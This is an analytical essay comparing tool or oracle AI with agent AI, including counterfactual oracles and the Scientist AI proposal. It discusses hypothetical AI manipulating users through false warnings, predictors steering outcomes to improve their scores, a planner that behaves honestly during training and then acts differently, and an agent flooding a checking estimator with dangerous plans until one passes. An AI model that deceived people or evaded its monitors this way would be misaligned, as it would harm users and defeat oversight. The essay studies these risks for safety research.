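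Karnofsky describes an agent and a tool as two short sets of instructions. Both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity P, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool summarises the calculation for its user, including the action's likely effects and other actions that scored well. Programmers who can separate the calculation from the action can choose which version to build. Karnofsky sees no reason to expect the tool to deceive anyone, because none of its instructions is to make P large in the world. If it needs more data, it can recommend how to collect them.

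Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in the same year that nobody knows how to make and operate a very advanced oracle safely either, according to Steve Byrnes's summary in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*. Much of the difficulty is in having the tool summarise its reasoning. A chess program's full reason for a move may be a tree of millions of positions, which no player could read. A tool that designs a protein to treat cancer may be unable to give a reason that any biologist could check. So the tool has to select what to tell people, and its designers have to specify what makes one explanation better than another.

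If the tool selects explanations by their results, it has a goal. Suppose a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. A report that death is certain and imminent might lead the patient to give up on treatment and life, which would get rid of the disease at no cost. Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools versus agents* that the criterion for a good summary plays the role of an agent's utility function. If the criterion is whether people will later agree that the summary was good, a plan that alters their minds could score very well. People can't fix this by comparing summaries of the tool's real plans, because they don't know what the summaries leave out.

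Whether this argument works depends on how the tool scores its plans. Suppose a greenhouse tool can show the grower any of these:

| What the tool shows | Cooling if the grower does it | Chance that the grower does it | Expected cooling from showing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Replace the vents" | 6 degrees | 0.30 | 1.8 degrees |
| "Hang shade cloth" | 4 degrees | 0.90 | 3.6 degrees |
| "Replace the vents", with a false warning that the crop is dying | 6 degrees | 0.95 | 5.7 degrees |

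A tool that scores plans by what would happen if the grower carried them out ranks new vents first, and giving the false warning would not improve the score. If the tool instead scores plans by the effects of displaying them, it will issue the warning. Karnofsky's instructions describe the first method, and Armstrong's worries about manipulation apply mainly to the second.

But the difference is harder to maintain for long plans, because people can stop halfway. Armstrong imagines a plan that begins with killing Abdul and then Beatrice. People would abandon it after a few murders, so it wouldn't achieve its aim and the tool wouldn't rank it highly. For the same reason, the tool would give a high rank to plans that people won't want to stop until it is too late. It would also do so for plans that keep bringing people back for more advice, since the tool is one of the most useful resources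 they have. Armstrong concludes that tool AI is only slightly safer than a free agent. His argument seems weaker for tools whose reasoning people can inspect, such as a route planner whose distances anyone can check.

### Competition from agents

Even a perfectly safe tool would have to compete with agents. Gwern argues that agents will usually win, partly because people want results more than advice. For example, someone who asks for directions would rather be driven there.

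Waiting for a person also takes up a larger share of the total time as the machine gets faster. Suppose a program takes nine minutes to prepare a trade and a person takes one minute to approve it. Removing the person would save only a tenth of the time. If a better program prepares the trade in five seconds, removing the person makes the whole process 13 times as fast. The person may not add much accuracy either. In advanced chess, where people play with the help of chess programs, the human players at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, according to Gwern, players increasingly won because their human opponents made errors, such as mouse slips.

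Gwern also argues that agents will become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a grower knows that a crop starts to wilt somewhere within a range of 64 small temperature steps, and each trial shows whether it wilts at the temperature tested. A program that always tests the middle of the remaining range finds the right step in six trials, while randomly chosen temperatures would typically need more than a hundred to narrow it down as far. Similarly, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo reached a professional level by learning to predict human moves, but became superhuman by playing against itself.

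These examples are a stronger case for adding search and experiment to a predictor than for giving it goals. A tool could recommend each of the six temperatures and leave the grower to run the trials, which would take longer but be just as accurate. Bengio and colleagues likewise argue that people can use probabilistic predictions to design experiments without building an agent. But if learning takes millions of trials, as in self-play, people couldn't approve each one and would have to let the program run them, at least in simulation.

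Gwern also offers a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can refrain from every action except communicating, so it can do anything a tool can. Gwern adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and has to look far enough ahead for exploration to be worthwhile. The proof compares what the two kinds of system could do at their best, so it doesn't show that a buyer should trust an agent's advice as much as a tool's. An agent with the wrong goal could have a reason to give dishonest advice even if it were able to give honest advice.

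### Stopping at oracles

Karnofsky had expected the objection that people would build agents to gain power over their rivals. He answered that anyone reckless enough to do so would probably ignore research on safe agents too, so the remedy would be security measures to stop them. He and Byrnes both accept that rivalry creates pressure to build agents, but Byrnes argues that this pressure is a reason to stop at oracles.

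Byrnes assumes that researchers have already found out how to build a capable, honest oracle. If it isn't capable enough, people can ask it how to design a better one. They will also have to agree on a limit at some point, because a less restricted design will always be more effective than the safest known one. An oracle seems a convenient limit because a rule that advanced AI systems may only put pixels on a screen is simple, and outside inspectors might be able to check it. A rule about how much impact an agent may have would be much vaguer. A rogue employee might also find it harder to turn an oracle into a dangerous agent than to remove the restraints from an existing agent.

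Readers objected that a person who approves every recommendation without understanding it satisfies the rule but hardly limits the system. A company could also insist that its latest upgrade was still a narrow program and so exempt from the rule. Byrnes agreed that his comparison would be pointless if no such limit could hold. He offered the argument with low confidence and added in 2022 that it no longer reflected his thinking.

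The technical barrier looks especially doubtful for language models. Fornasiere and colleagues state that developers can easily make a model of human text goal-directed with scaffolding, further training on instructions or reinforcement learning. Bengio and colleagues observed in 2025 that the leading companies were concentrating on general-purpose agents. So far, developers have largely behaved as the economic claim predicts, even though their systems could have remained tools.

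### When people follow the plans

A tool can have large effects on the world without anyone turning it into an agent. Gwern describes drivers who follow a navigation app as appendages of the app, and notes that their combined choices can make traffic worse. This can happen through Braess's paradox, in which opening an extra road slows everyone down.

Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a town by one of two routes. Each route has a narrow road, which takes one minute for every 100 cars on it, and a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes. The narrow road comes first on one route and last on the other. If the drivers split evenly, each narrow road takes 20 minutes and every journey takes 65. Now the app shows drivers a shortcut that takes no time and lets them use both narrow roads instead of a wide one. The first driver to use it needs only about 40 minutes. Once everyone uses it, the journey takes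 40 + 40 = 80 minutes, but nobody gains by switching back, because either old route would take 85. The app has given each driver the best available route, and every journey now takes 15 minutes longer than it did before.

An oracle can also supply the forecasts for somebody else's plans. This doesn't make it an agent, because an honest oracle doesn't choose its answers for their effects. But the person asking can still use the answers to steer the world towards what they want, which can be very dangerous if they have bad aims. Taking the goals out of a predictor therefore removes one source of danger, but the person and the predictor together can optimise just as well.

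### Predictors that plan

The developmental claim is harder to assess, because training for prediction might produce goals in several ways. One is imitation. People write with purposes, so a model that predicts text has to learn how people pursue goals. Gwern thought the danger of planners hidden inside tools was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, a 2020 language model, could imitate agents after training only on prediction.

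A predictor can model a goal without having it. To predict a chess master's next move, it may have to search for good moves, but it has to do this for both players, and its predictions don't favour either side. Similarly, in the view of Fornasiere and colleagues, a model of human text isn't goal-directed as a predictor but can behave like an agent when someone uses it to generate text in a context that sets a goal.

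Another argument is that a predictor might acquire a goal of its own in order to predict better. It goes roughly like this:

1. A hard domain contains too many situations for memorised rules, so training favours general methods of working out the answer.
2. These methods involve thousands of selections, such as what to compute next and when to stop, and training makes them serve accuracy.
3. A sufficiently general predictor will understand that it could also improve its accuracy by getting more computers or influencing the events it predicts.
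4. A system already organised around accuracy would naturally use these new means too.

The weak point is the step from serving accuracy inside a computation to seeking accuracy by any means. Ordinary training doesn't reward that step. Suppose a published forecast q changes the true probability of a bank run to p(q). The expected squared error is p(q) − 2q · p(q) + q², and its rate of change is

2(q − p(q)) + p′(q) · (1 − 2q)

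where p′(q) is how fast the true probability changes with the forecast. The first term represents the benefit of moving the forecast towards the truth. The second represents the benefit of making the event easier to predict. If 0.6 is a self-confirming forecast and p′ is 0.5 there, the first term is zero and the second is −0.1, so a higher forecast would reduce the expected error. But a standard training update treats the recorded outcome as fixed, so it uses only the first term. Any part of a network that sacrificed accuracy on the present question to influence later ones would increase the loss, and the update would weaken it.

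Defenders of the argument reply that a planner able to recognise training could predict honestly during it and start exerting influence later. It would fit the training data perfectly, so the updates wouldn't weaken it. But a predictor that became useless after release would fit just as well, so the fit doesn't favour either of them over an honest predictor. The reply depends on which kind of system training is likely to find, and a planner's early, clumsy attempts at influence would presumably have made its predictions less accurate before it got good at hiding them.

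*Underspecification of Oracle AI*, by Rubi and Johannes, gives some reasons for optimism. Honest reporting is simpler than maximising a score, because an honest predictor only has to calculate its estimates, while a score-maximiser has to do further calculations. Rubi and Johannes also think training would more likely than not produce a myopic oracle, which considers only the current question. An oracle whose goal was to give the most correct answers in total would try to attract easy questions, and one whose goal was to make the fewest errors would try to avoid questions altogether.

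However, Rubi and Johannes stress that historical training data contain no cases in which the oracle's answer affected the outcome. The data therefore can't determine what the oracle will do in such cases. Nothing in training specifically pushes towards myopia, and they knew of no way to guarantee or test for it.

A simple test could distinguish some predictors that choose answers by their effects from those that don't. The tester asks the model whether the next card put on the table will be a heart, and explains that the card will be the queen of hearts if the model answers "yes" and a random card if it answers "no". "Yes" is certain to be right, while "no" is right only three times in four, so a model that maximises its score should say "yes". A "no" is some evidence that the model doesn't choose answers by their effects. An advanced model might recognise the test, though, so the test would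 be more informative if it were used to assess a training method on weaker models.

The developmental claim therefore remains unproven for systems trained only on fixed records. It is much more plausible if developers then use reinforcement learning to reward a model for the results of its actions, because this training rewards influence over the world.

### Counterfactual oracles

Armstrong has proposed a way to train an oracle so that influencing events never improves its score. For each question, the oracle writes an answer, and a random device then decides whether anyone may read it. Usually people read and use the answer, and the oracle learns nothing from what happens next. On a small share of occasions, the answer stays hidden until the outcome is known. An automatic system then scores the answer, and only these cases count for training. The oracle should learn to predict

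P(outcome | evidence, nobody reads the answer)

which doesn't depend on what the answer is.

This removes the loop that made some predictions impossible. The grower in the earlier example opens the vents whenever the forecast is above 33 degrees, so no ordinary forecast can be right on a hot day. A counterfactual oracle can correctly predict that the house would reach 36 degrees if nobody read its answer. The grower reads this, opens the vents and gets 30 degrees. The answer is useful because it describes what would otherwise have happened.

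The method needs many questions because only the hidden answers provide training cases. If the device hides one answer in a hundred, 1,000 training cases require 100,000 questions. The method also requires that hidden answers stay hidden, that the oracle can't tamper with the scoring system, and that the oracle is myopic, meaning that it optimises only its score on the current question. An oracle that also optimised its scores on later questions could still distort the answers that people do read.

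Rubi and Johannes describe several ways in which influence could return:

- People who don't get an answer may rephrase the question and ask again. If they read the second answer, it can affect the outcome used to score the first.
- Two companies may each have an oracle. Suppose both oracles forecast a bank run with probability 0.95. Each assumes that nobody will read its own forecast, but depositors can still read the other one and panic, so both forecasts are correct. Two forecasts of 0.05 would be correct as well.
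- If the oracle imagines a world in which it doesn't exist, it may predict that people will build another oracle and follow that one's answer.

Forecasting what would happen in a world where no oracles can exist would avoid all three, but nobody can observe such a world to score the forecasts. The forecasts would also be less useful. For example, a world without AI might still produce good research, but we would learn little from it about which AI policies work.

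A separate objection is that counterfactual oracles could not compete with agents. An oracle that learns to plan by predicting what human experts would write may have to emulate them accurately and faster than they can think before its plans are better than theirs. An agent that plans by its own methods could reach the same level with less computing power. Oracles would come too late to help if agents can gain a decisive advantage over everyone else before any system can emulate a person even briefly. But if gaining that advantage takes more ability than emulating people for long periods, oracles could do much of the remaining safety research first.

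One reply is that planning doesn't require emulating anybody, since Google Maps finds routes without simulating an expert driver. But Google Maps works on a map supplied by people, while a system for general research would have to build its own models of unfamiliar subjects. How much efficiency an oracle would lose seems to be an empirical question, and these arguments include no measurements.

### The Scientist AI

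In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed the Scientist AI, a more detailed plan for separating prediction from agency. It combines a world model that generates theories to explain data with a second part that calculates the probability of an answer given a question and those theories. They suggest using it to help human scientists, to help build more advanced AI safely, and to check the actions of AI agents. To prevent self-fulfilling predictions, the system could answer as if it didn't exist or had no effect on the rest of the world.

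In the 2026 overview by Fornasiere and colleagues, the system is built around an estimator, which outputs only probabilities, and a generator, which produces hypotheses, explanations and chains of reasoning. Only the estimator has to be neutral. If the generator produces a misleading argument, the estimator is supposed to give it a low probability, and the generator's outputs need the estimator's approval.

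Their training data attribute claims to sources, which they call contextualization. The sentence "the Sun revolves around the Earth" is false, but it is true that Ptolemy wrote it. The estimator learns from the second kind of fact and infers whether the original claim is true. In odds form, Bayes' rule gives

odds after the statements = odds before × Π_i P(statement_i | claim is true) / P(statement_i | claim is false)

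A thousand posts by people who would call the Earth flat whatever its shape leave the odds unchanged, because each post multiplies them by 1. Three independent surveyors who agree, and who are each right 90% of the time, each multiply the odds by 9, for a combined factor of 729. Weighing sources this way addresses the danger of acquiring goals by imitation, because the estimator treats persuasive writing as evidence about the writer. It still has to work out which sources are reliable and independent, and any mistaken attributions would enter the data as facts.

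The other main safeguard, consequence invariance, requires that neither the finished estimator nor any update to it depend on a choice of utility function over the effects of its predictions. This excludes both reinforcement learning from results in the world and training that looks ahead to future performance. Fornasiere and colleagues start from a randomly initialised network, which is very unlikely to have a coherent goal by chance, and aim for an ideal scientist with no preferences. Consequence invariance is meant to keep goals from forming during training. It removes a direct incentive for influence, but Rubi and Johannes's point still applies, because not rewarding influence doesn't determine how the network behaves in new situations.

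The estimator must also account for the fact that publishing a forecast can change the outcome. During training, the developers would ask it for the probability of an event if it were to output q, for many values of q. Answering requires interventional predictions about the estimator's own outputs, and Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring the answers are accurate is an open problem. They suggest that if several forecasts are self-confirming, the choice among them should ignore their consequences, for example by taking the forecast that commits least about the future.

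Such a rule wouldn't take consequences into account, but it could still cause harm. In the bank example of Oesterheld and colleagues, the self-confirming probabilities of a run are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. If committing least means staying closest to even odds, the rule selects 0.6, which makes a run six times as likely as a forecast of 0.1 would. If the self-confirming forecasts were 0.05 and 0.95, the two would tie. People may therefore want to withhold some forecasts, and Bengio and colleagues propose a further check that would block answers with unacceptable effects, such as influencing an election.

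The system wouldn't seek out new evidence either. If two theories fit the data equally well, it would average their predictions rather than try to find out which is right. In the greenhouse, for example, it wouldn't test the new misting system, even if a one-day trial would be worthwhile. It could presumably calculate the value of the trial, but people would have to ask it to and then run the trial themselves.

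Both papers mainly argue for a design. Bengio and colleagues say they make their case without equations, and claim that the system would become safer with more computing power because it would get closer to the single best solution of its training problem. This depends on the objective being right and on the approximation improving where it matters. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as under way, with much still to do. For the split between generator and estimator, they cite results on proof systems, in which a limited but trustworthy checker can make good use of advice from a powerful but untrusted source. These results are solid, but they rely on checking each step of a proof, and nobody can check a drug's effects that way before trying it.

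If the estimator is used to check agents' plans, an agent can get a dangerous plan approved by submitting many of them. If the estimator wrongly approves one dangerous plan in 1,000, and its errors on different plans are independent, an agent that submits 1,000 different dangerous plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved (1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63). The agent may also choose plans because they are likely to pass, which would raise that chance. As in any search over imperfect forecasts, accuracy on average isn't enough. Limiting the number of attempts would help, as would treating repeated rejections as a warning about the agent.

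### Which claim survives

The economic claim is the strongest of the three. Agents save their users time, they can run more experiments than people could approve, and many predictors need only a little scaffolding to become agents. Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of disasters may slow this down, so the claim describes a pressure that people can resist if they accept some loss. The conceptual claim fails. The developmental claim is plausible for systems that developers reward for their effects on the world, but unsettled for systems that learn only to predict.

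If the economic claim is right, a system like the Scientist AI is unlikely to replace agents by being more useful than they are. It is more promising as a check on agents, because a checker doesn't have to outperform the agents it checks. But somebody still has to require the check and accept the delay it causes, and the agents' users have the least reason to adopt it voluntarily.
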